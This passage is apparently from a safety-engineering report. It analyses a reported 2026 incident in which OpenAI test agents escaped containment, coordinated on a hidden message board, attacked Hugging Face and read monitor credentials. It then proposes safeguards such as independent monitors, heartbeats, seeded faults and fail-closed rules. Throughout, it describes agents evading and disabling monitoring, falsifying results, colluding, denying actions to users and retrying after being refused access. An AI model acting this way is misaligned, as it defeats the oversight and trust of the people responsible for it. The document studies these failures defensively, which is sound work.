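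The monitoring tool was also within the agents' reach. On 19 July, less than three hours after the tool raised its alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including some of the tool's own credentials. OpenAI reports no attempt to use those credentials against the tool. If an agent had used them that way, a single break-in could have defeated both containment and detection.

### Where the feedback broke

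The most damaging break was inside OpenAI. By 27 June, at least two groups of employees had seen the message board. Yet when OpenAI made its repairs on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. In STPA terms, their process model was of a package server with security holes. Those holes had been fixed, so restarting the tests would have seemed reasonable.

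The way OpenAI classified the problem may have contributed. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team usually wants to know whether an outsider has broken in. Such a team would be reassured to learn that the suspicious activity comes from the company's own test, even though this is bad news about whether the company still controls its agents.

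On 16 October, three US government bodies published voluntary guidance that avoids this difficulty. The Vanguard USA reports that it defines a control incident by the agents' actions, which must be significant and uninstructed, and must compromise the operator's controls. The activity on 27 June would probably have qualified, regardless of where it came from.

The training process had a fast feedback loop, but it rewarded the wrong behaviour. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run behind the main model in the attack and found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on, and that the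 more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

This helps explain why the July repairs failed. Rebuilding the package service erased the old messages and removed one opportunity, but it couldn't undo the training that had made the model better at finding others. Some of the agents that resumed testing came from a model trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and within a day they had built a new board. The agent that started the main one appears not to have known of any earlier board.

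The test's scoring gave no warning either. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts to see how an agent had reached its answer. An agent that cheated could therefore have received a perfect score, and anyone looking only at the results would have thought it unusually capable.

### Agents that knew and did not report

Wijk and colleagues found that none of the 1,200 agents tried to alert a human, though in principle any of them could have. Only three to six considered it. The agents' reasons for not reporting included that it wasn't their task and that they had no way to reach anyone. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents could read them.

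The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. One decided not to take part, and a few others held back from particular steps. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack joined in. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

If the agents had decided independently and each had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the probability that none of the 1,200 would do so would have been about six in a million. Either the chance was far below 1% or the agents' decisions were closely linked, and probably both. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the agents were reading one another's messages. Adding more copies of that model would have barely raised the chance of a warning.

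Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 20% showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false results, nearly all from small and obvious experiments. Chetan Arora, quoted by The Indian Express, slightly overstates this by describing it as one in five agents trying to hide what they had done. The 20% figure measures interest rather than attempts, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

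OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues. Its monitors may read a different record, or its statement may refer only to training. If a monitor did read falsified results, it would share a fault with the agent it's watching.

The investigation had a similar weakness because it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues used them because they could not read millions of words of transcripts in six days. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked samples by hand and traced messages back to the agents that sent them, so the broad findings look reliable, but the finer classifications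 are less certain. In a sample of 100 agents, about 60% seemed to join the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked and about 30% mainly to find solutions, but nobody had time to check those labels carefully.

### OpenAI's replay of its production safeguards

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses in its products would have caught the attack. After the incident, it ran Codex's review model on records of agents that took part. In "preliminary experiments", the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

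This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and chose what to publish. It doesn't say how many records it used or what share it means by "most". It also gives no false-alarm rate, which is a serious omission for a hacking test.

The usefulness of such a model would have depended on what happened after it flagged something. Suppose it flags 60% of dangerous actions and an agent takes ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten go unflagged is about one in 10,000, so the model would be an excellent alarm. It would be a much weaker barrier, because 40% of dangerous actions would still get through and the agent could keep trying. The misses probably wouldn't be independent, though. If the model consistently misses one type of action, an agent that finds that type can keep using it with little chance of being flagged.

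In Codex, the review model can block a command or ask the user to confirm it. The thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests didn't each have a user to ask, so OpenAI would have had to block flagged commands automatically or hire people to answer the confirmation requests. OpenAI's responders had received a correct warning on 27 June and let the run continue. More warnings might have changed their minds, but the replay can't show that.

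A replay also holds the agents' behaviour fixed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to evade automated checks, so some would probably have looked for ways round the review model if it had blocked them. The replay could therefore be too optimistic. It could also be too pessimistic, because blocking an early action might have prevented the message board from forming, and without the board most of the later actions would not have happened.

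OpenAI also claims that its standard product instructions and software can cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though its report credits this to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to Codex's in another. That would be a large improvement, but running many agents could undo much of it. If 12 agents had used the message board instead of 1,200, they could still have shared a way onto the internet.

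Second, OpenAI says the system that now monitors the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That alert might have been clearer than the real one on 27 June, because it would have shown what the agents intended, but the real one came earlier, two weeks before the break-in.

Reasoning monitors may also become less effective with newer models. The agents in July were very open about their plans in their reasoning, but OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Some monitoring also works only after the fact, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, warns that an action may already have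 finished when the monitor identifies a concern.

The replay makes it likely that the production safeguards would have raised many more alarms. It doesn't show that the safeguards would have stopped the attack, because that also depends on how the agents and responders would have reacted.

### Critics and outside investigators

US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the agents' efforts to evade monitoring had been more extensive than the company first disclosed. He also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. Wijk and colleagues describe a more cooperative OpenAI, which invited them back twice and supplied more data when they asked. But they were limited to seven questions about the agents, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Although they had good access to the agents' behaviour, their mandate did not include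 examining why the warnings had no effect.

The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers searching online discovered 15,000 edits on a German wiki, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board in May. OpenAI knew about the case but had declined to disclose it. If other companies had heard about it earlier, they might have checked whether their own agents were communicating similarly.

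METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model in the attack, so they could describe its behaviour but not test what caused it.

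The law may not fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, the state's attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough oversight. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports the further allegation that the company ignored warning signs. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's own record is fairly good evidence that another escape was foreseeable, but weaker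 evidence that an attack on Hugging Face in particular was. Staff investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so "ignored" is too strong for those. It may be fair for the May observation, unless OpenAI took action that its report leaves out.

### Medicare and other late discoveries

OpenAI discovered some incidents only when it reviewed its records. On 23 September, the company began disclosing that its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. One agent had the harmless task of summarising public data on medical spending. When the Australian Medicare website refused it access, it found another way in. Arora was referring to this case when he said that a second attempt after a refusal should count as a red flag.

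No single step in the Medicare case looks as dramatic as the attack on Hugging Face, so people are more likely to be slow to escalate it. A monitor that flagged the second attempt could have prompted someone to contact the Australian government straight away. Instead, OpenAI has had to search for such cases in 50 petabytes of data, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. An organisation that didn't notice an intrusion itself may hear about it only when the search reaches the relevant records.

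In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had weakened its monitoring or suppressed alerts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI said the agents had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission" to do so.

California's complaint suggests that OpenAI remained slow to act on warnings even after improving its detection. On 20 September, according to IBTimes UK, an agent allegedly escaped from its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. In July, the equivalent delay had been five and a half hours.

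## Engineering methods for independent safeguards and working feedback

OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that several safeguards depended on, and the early warnings did not stop the tests. Fixing these problems means removing what the safeguards have in common and making sure somebody acts on a warning or a suspicious silence.

### Checklists for shared causes

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist for estimating β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause. The checklist covers whether the cables of two channels run along separate routes, whether different people designed the channels without talking to each other, and whether different people maintain them at different times. Each good answer earns points, and the total gives a β of between 1% and 10% for a pair of sensors or valves. Hauge and colleagues recommended 11% to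 20% based on field data they collected, so the checklist is more useful for finding things to fix than for measuring β.

Under SAE's ARP4761 guidelines, aircraft designers perform a common-mode analysis of the fault tree. At each AND gate, several things must all fail, and the calculation multiplies their probabilities as if the failures were independent. The designers look for reasons why the failures might not be independent, and for each reason they find, they either change the design or explain in writing why the risk is acceptable.

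The coding agent's company could do the same for the gate that joins the monitor and the approver.

| Question | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Do both get their facts from one source? | Both rely on the agent's count of matching accounts | The database does the counting |
| Do both need the same software? | Both read the log pipeline | The database sends requests straight to the approver |
| Can one setting turn off both? | Test mode does | Test mode no longer works with production passwords |
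| Can one person weaken both? | One manager sets the alert threshold and the approver's time limit | Two managers, one for each |
| Do both use the same definition of harm? | Both follow the policy on test accounts | The billing team checks the policy against real customers |
| Does one see the other's answer? | The approver sees the monitor's score | The score stays hidden until the approver has answered |

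A checklist covers only the links that somebody thought to ask about, and it goes out of date. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The company should therefore repeat the exercise every year and whenever it changes a shared component.

### Monitors of a different lineage

Replacing the monitor with a model from another developer is the most obvious way to reduce shared blind spots. Ghanem notes that changing the developer removes the shared training procedure but only some of the shared lineage. The new monitor may have been trained on the same public code, and it will still read the same log and apply the same policy.

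The company therefore has to measure the benefit. It can run the old and new monitors on the same commands for a few weeks and compare how often each misses the agent's errors. If the new monitor misses more in total, its independence may not be worth having. Ghanem cites a study in which adding unrelated library functions to a program changed GPT-4's verdict on its security in about a quarter of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result illustrates that a monitor can differ from the agent and still be unreliable. Using a second developer's monitor also lets that developer see the company's code.

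Models of a different lineage are useful in investigations too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a document that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend that people verify the key facts of an incident and that models from outside the agent's family cross-check them. The researchers from METR and Redwood would have benefited from such a cross-check, since they used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate agents that included copies of the same model.

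### Deterministic checks

When the company can state a rule exactly, an ordinary program can enforce it. For a deletion, the database could run the command provisionally, count the accounts it affects, and cancel the command if any of those accounts has made a payment in the past year. This check shares no training data with the agent and does not use the agent's explanation.

Ghanem describes the weakness of such tools as limited coverage rather than a lack of independence. They catch only the faults someone wrote them to catch. The payment rule protects paying customers but not a charity with a free account, and it can't be used to judge whether the deletion was a good idea.

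Making actions reversible helps with mistakes that no rule anticipates. After its agent deleted the entrepreneur's records, Replit automatically separated development data from production data, made it easier to restore earlier versions, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The coding agent's company could hide deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them, though this would not protect data that the agent had already sent to an outsider.

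Ghanem combines rules and reversibility in what he calls an action envelope. A named person decides in advance which reversible actions the agent may take without asking, and others check a sample afterwards. For example, the agent might be allowed to hide up to 100 accounts a day that have never made a payment. If 380 of the 400 requests on a busy morning fell inside the envelope, the approver would have only 20 to read and could spend much longer on each. The envelope then becomes a shared cause of failure, because a mistake in it removes the approver from every action it covers.

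### Logs the agent cannot change

The Vanguard USA, citing The Verge, describes the two cases of weakened monitoring that OpenAI disclosed in October. In one, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitoring integration from a user's code because the example it was following did not have one. When the user asked, the agent denied it. In the other, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent turned off automatic security alerts on Slack. It justified this with an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages to OpenAI's team.

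Both agents had permission to change the code or settings that the monitoring depended on. The remedy, which the US agencies also recommend, is to keep logs, monitors and alert settings under an account the agents can't use. The coding agent could then add entries to its log but not edit or delete them.

An even better record comes from the system that receives the agent's commands. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and checking it against the receiving system's own log. For the coding agent, that means the database's log. If the agent reports 312 commands and the database recorded 315, somebody should look for the other three. Mitiga has an interest in selling security services, but the advice is sound because the check doesn't depend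 on the agent's honesty or accuracy. The check still fails if an outage in a shared pipeline hides both logs, or if nobody compares them.

### Judgement before the verdict

In blind review, the approver records a decision before the software shows the monitor's score. The approval request shows the command, the database's count of affected accounts, and whether the change can be undone. If the decision and the score disagree, the software holds the command until a second person reviews it.

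Blind review prevents the monitor's score from influencing the approver, provided that the approver can't guess it. An approver who sees only flagged commands knows that the monitor flagged each one, so the company has to mix in some unflagged commands, which takes up reviewing time. Blind review also doesn't address fatigue or a policy that both layers misinterpret.

Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. Suppose the monitor wrongly clears one command in 100. An approver who catches half of those errors would disagree, on average, five times in 1,000 cleared commands, and would have less than a 1% chance of never disagreeing. An approver who never disagrees over those 1,000 commands is therefore almost certainly catching fewer than half of the errors. Real errors are usually much rarer than one in 100, so the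 company would need to seed faults to learn anything within a reasonable time.

In experiments on other AI-assisted decisions, people relied less on the AI when they had to answer before seeing its output. Ghanem proposes testing whether this requirement also makes a reviewer's errors less correlated with an AI model's, but reports no results.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signal that a working component sends at regular intervals, so a missed signal is a reason to investigate. The coding agent's monitor could send one every minute to a small separate program, called a watchdog, which pages the responder when the signals stop.

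Requiring more missed signals before paging a responder reduces false alarms but delays detection. If signals are sent once a minute and one in 1,000 is lost by chance, paging after a single loss would cause about 1.4 false pages a day. Requiring three losses in a row would nearly eliminate these pages if the losses were independent, but it would leave the agent unwatched for about three minutes, long enough for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take 18 actions.

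A simple heartbeat shows only that the monitor is running. FirstEnergy's alarm program was running during the 2003 blackout, but it was frozen. A better heartbeat sends the monitor a harmless test command that should score high, and the check passes only if the alert reaches the responder's phone system. If an agent turned off the alerts, as GPT-6.1 Sol did, the test alert would stop arriving too.

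The watchdog needs its own server, network connection and way of reaching the responder, or one outage could disable both it and the monitor. The watchdog can also fail, so the responder's phone should show a warning when it hasn't received a signal from the watchdog for a few minutes. Heartbeats reveal silent breakdowns, but they don't reveal a monitor that handles the test command correctly and misses harder ones.

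### Seeded faults through the whole chain

To find out what the monitor misses, the company can send it seeded faults. Suppose it sends 100 dangerous-looking commands aimed at dummy accounts, and the monitor catches all of them. This doesn't prove a miss rate of zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

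The company can therefore be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than about 3% of such commands. When there are no misses, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeds, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 seeds, and below 0.1% about 3,000. One miss in 100 seeds raises the upper bound to about 4.7%.

The bound applies only to faults like the seeds. The example monitor that misses 1% of easy commands and 60% of hard ones has an overall miss rate of 6.9%. If all 100 seeds were easy, it would have a 37% chance of catching every one, and the company would then report a miss rate below 3%. Ten hard seeds would almost certainly have exposed the problem, since the monitor has about a one in 10,000 chance of catching all ten. The company should draw hard seeds from past incidents and deliberate attempts to fool the monitor.

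The company can also test the people and software that come after the monitor by letting the same seeds continue to the reviewer and the responder. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Stage | Seeds that get this far, out of 100 | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alert | 97 | 3 |
| Reviewer passes it on | 90 | 7 |
| Page reaches the responder | 89 | 1 |
| Responder halts the agent within ten minutes | 71 | 18 |

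A company that tested only the monitor would report a 3% miss rate, even though the whole chain fails 29% of the time. A perfect monitor would prevent failure on at most three seeds, while a faster halt could prevent it on up to 18.

The seeds have to be harmless even if every layer misses them, and somebody outside the team must keep a list of them so that a real attack doesn't pass for a test. They take up people's time, but they may also make reviewers more alert, because threats, real or seeded, become less rare in the queue. In the signal-detection example, where nine in 1,009 alerts were real, a reviewer trying to make the fewest mistakes missed 91% of the real ones. Adding 91 seeds a day would reduce the miss rate to 56% and take about four and a half hours of reviewing. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

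Full-scale tests outside AI show that organisations can differ in how well they detect attacks. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks by CISA on two critical-infrastructure organisations that had asked for them. At one, CISA's team took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security centre flagging it. At the other, the security centre caught and isolated the first intrusion.

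### Failing open and failing closed

The company has to decide in advance what the agent may do when a safeguard is broken. A layer that fails open lets work continue but blocks nothing, while one that fails closed protects the database but stops work during every monitoring outage. The company can choose differently for different actions.

| Agent's action when the monitor is down | What happens | Reason |
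|---|---|---|
| Reading the layout of a database | It continues | It changes nothing |
| Editing code in a test copy | It continues, and a reviewer checks it later | Engineers can undo it |
| Installing new code with automatic rollback | It waits ten minutes, then stops | Engineers can undo it, but customers may notice |
| Deleting or exporting customer records | It stops at once | Nobody can fully undo it |
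| Moving records between two databases | The current batch finishes or rolls back, then it stops | An abrupt halt could leave records split between them |

Failing closed, so that work stops when a monitor breaks, also removes an AI agent's incentive to break the monitor. If commands run unchecked while the monitor is down, an agent struggling with an obstacle can make progress by breaking it, and training may reward the agent for doing so. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US agencies recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for harmful activity.

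The main danger of failing closed is that people will work around it. If the monitor goes down twice a week and developers lose an afternoon each time, somebody will eventually add a bypass and forget to remove it. A fail-closed monitor therefore has to be reliable, and any bypass should expire automatically after an hour or so.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI changed how its staff handle alerts from the systems that monitor its models' written reasoning. These systems now notify security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after finding something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It was also developing software to end a test automatically if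 nobody answers the page.

On 27 June, the responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required a reason to let it continue. Suppose a company gets 100 severe alerts a year, of which five are real. Within 30 minutes, responders confirm two of the real alerts and clear 70 of the 95 false ones. That leaves 28 unresolved alerts, three real and 25 false.

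Stopping work by default lets the company catch three real incidents a year that would otherwise continue, but it also interrupts harmless work 25 times. At 12 hours per interruption, the company loses 300 hours of work a year to false stops, or 100 hours for each extra incident caught. Stopping by default is worthwhile if an average incident does more damage than losing 100 hours of work. Better diagnostic tools reduce this loss by helping responders clear more false alarms in time to avoid a stop.

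The default also gives a team that wants its test to continue a reason to help responders quickly instead of waiting. But it also gives that team a reason to argue that the alert is false, or to get similar alerts reclassified as less severe. The rule might not have helped in June. The alert on 27 June came from a network-monitoring tool, but OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of written reasoning. Responders might also have called the alert a false positive once they traced it to a test, although the scanning was real.

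An agent could finish a mass deletion long before the thirty-minute deadline, and the page itself may also be delayed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from NIST workshop participants that agents' failures may develop faster than people can respond. The alternative is to pause the agent first and investigate afterwards. In the example, this would add at most 35 hours of pauses a year, half an hour for each of the 70 false alarms that responders clear. That seems worthwhile for agents that can do irreversible damage.

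The two-hour delay that California alleges in September is already a reason to doubt that the rule works reliably. If the allegation is true, either nobody received a page or the page did not lead to a pause in time.

### Drills, restarts and repairs

An escalation drill tests whether responders can stop the agent in practice. The company sends an unannounced alert at three in the morning and times how long responders take to end the agent's processes and disable its password. Ghanem recommends comparing this time with how quickly the harm would happen. If a mass deletion takes four minutes and the responder typically needs 11, the company can't rely on the responder to prevent it and needs a rule that blocks mass deletions. Drills should include awkward cases, such as a responder who is on a plane or a manager who wants the work to continue. Discussing a scenario around a table can reveal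 that nobody knows who may authorise a halt, but it doesn't test whether equipment such as pagers works.

The US practices set a stricter standard for restarting tests than OpenAI did in July. According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend checking that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work, and confirming that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. For the coding agent, that means feeding the harmful deletion and several variations of it to the repaired monitor. Engineers should keep some variations aside while they adjust the monitor, or it may end up recognising only one command. The incident then becomes a new seeded fault, so that a later update can't undo the repair unnoticed.

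The agencies also warn that recovery from an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect in future. If a developer simply penalises an agent whenever the monitor flags it, the agent could trigger fewer alerts without behaving any better.

The same process should follow near misses, which the agencies define as events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. For example, if the approver catches a deletion that the monitor scored as safe, the monitor still needs fixing even though no customer was harmed.

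### Anthropic's measures and the US practices

OpenAI's plan and the US practices overlap a good deal.

| | OpenAI, August 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster | The least access a task needs, with a short list of permitted connections through a monitored gateway |
| Testing | Tripwires, automated probes and simulated attacks by OpenAI's own models | Simulated attacks by people and AI on controls and monitors, and outside auditors |
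| Response | A pause if staff can't dismiss a severe alert in 30 minutes | Automatic shutdown of affected runs and a pause for similar agents |
| Restart | Clearer authority over who approves it | Working monitors and controls, and senior leaders satisfied with the risk |

Shared blind spots are less of a problem when OpenAI's models attack OpenAI's defences in testing, because a similar agent is also less likely to find a hole that the testing model can't find. The next model may find it, however, so people and other developers' models should search too.

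Anthropic took a blunter approach, halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. It also built the monitors that block escapes from test environments. Blocking avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's rule, the wait for a human decision, but a mistaken block interrupts work immediately. The halt removed the danger while it lasted but could not by itself show whether the tests would be safe afterwards.

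The US practices are voluntary, though National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. They are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, so the coding agent's company would have to adapt them. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects that they neglect the outsiders whom agents harm. He also points out that their monitoring list omits the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. This omission is important for the coding agent because its most damaging actions would all use its database account.

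### The case against more layers

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Safety devices add more parts and interactions. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal designers had added for safety came loose and blocked coolant flow, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, OpenAI's December 2024 outage began with software meant to improve reliability.

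The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guarding nuclear facilities. Extra guards can make a facility less secure in three ways, and each has a counterpart in the coding agent's system.

Adding a safeguard can create hidden dependencies. For example, a second monitor needs access to the agent's logs and perhaps to customer data, so it adds another password to steal and another vendor whose updates can go wrong.

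People may also review less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking. Suppose one approver misses 10% of harmful commands. With two approvers, a harmful command gets through only if both miss it. But if each one's miss rate rises above about 32%, the pair misses more than the single approver did, even if their errors are independent.

Finally, extra protection can lead to overconfidence. Suppose a new monitor halves the share of harmful commands that get through, and the company responds by letting the agent take three times as many risky actions. The expected harm rises by 50%. Sagan's point is about organisations, so showing that the new monitor works well in a laboratory doesn't address it.

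Other researchers are more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that organisations with constant training and overlapping checks could run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. But flight crews practise every day and quickly see the results of their mistakes, whereas the people overseeing an AI agent may go months without seeing a real attack.

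Many of the methods described here answer these objections by making the system simpler or less tightly coupled. Removing the agent's permission to delete records, or ending the use of a shared password, removes a danger without adding a component. Hiding accounts for 30 days before erasing them gives people time to intervene, which reduces the tight coupling that worried Perrow. The objections apply with more force to second monitors, second approvers and watchdogs. The company can test the whole stack with and without each of these additions, using the same seeded faults, and remove any that doesn't reduce the number of faults that get through. It also has to watch whether people give the agent more freedom after a layer is added, because seeded faults won't reveal that.

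### Evidence from AI agents

Few of these methods have direct evidence from working AI agents. Monitors that can block an action or alert somebody in time have the best support. This evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with permission requests and from replays in which Anthropic and OpenAI ran their safeguards on past incidents. The developers designed and ran all these tests themselves.

The evidence for using monitors of different lineage comes from the experiments with code and test questions, where changing the model reduced shared errors but did not remove them. Deterministic checks have a good record in a related field. Ghanem reports that in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws. He treats this as a reason to allow agents more freedom where independent tools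 can check the results and mistakes do no damage. But the contest didn't test whether safeguards could restrain the systems.

Heartbeats, drills and seeded faults have long been used in other fields, and the arithmetic behind them applies to any component that can fail silently. None of the developers has published a comparison of agent systems with and without these methods. TechRadar reports that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach. It would be a useful start if developers published such delays for every incident, along with the results of their drills, so that outsiders could see whether the new measures were shortening the delays.

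Ghanem also proposes an experiment that would directly help the coding agent's company. It would compare people who approve every action with people who check a sample of actions inside an envelope, as the number of actions rises and the agent's error rate stays the same. He expects sampling to catch more errors at high volume because reviewers would have time to read what they check. He would be wrong if the approvers' catch rate held steady as volume rose.
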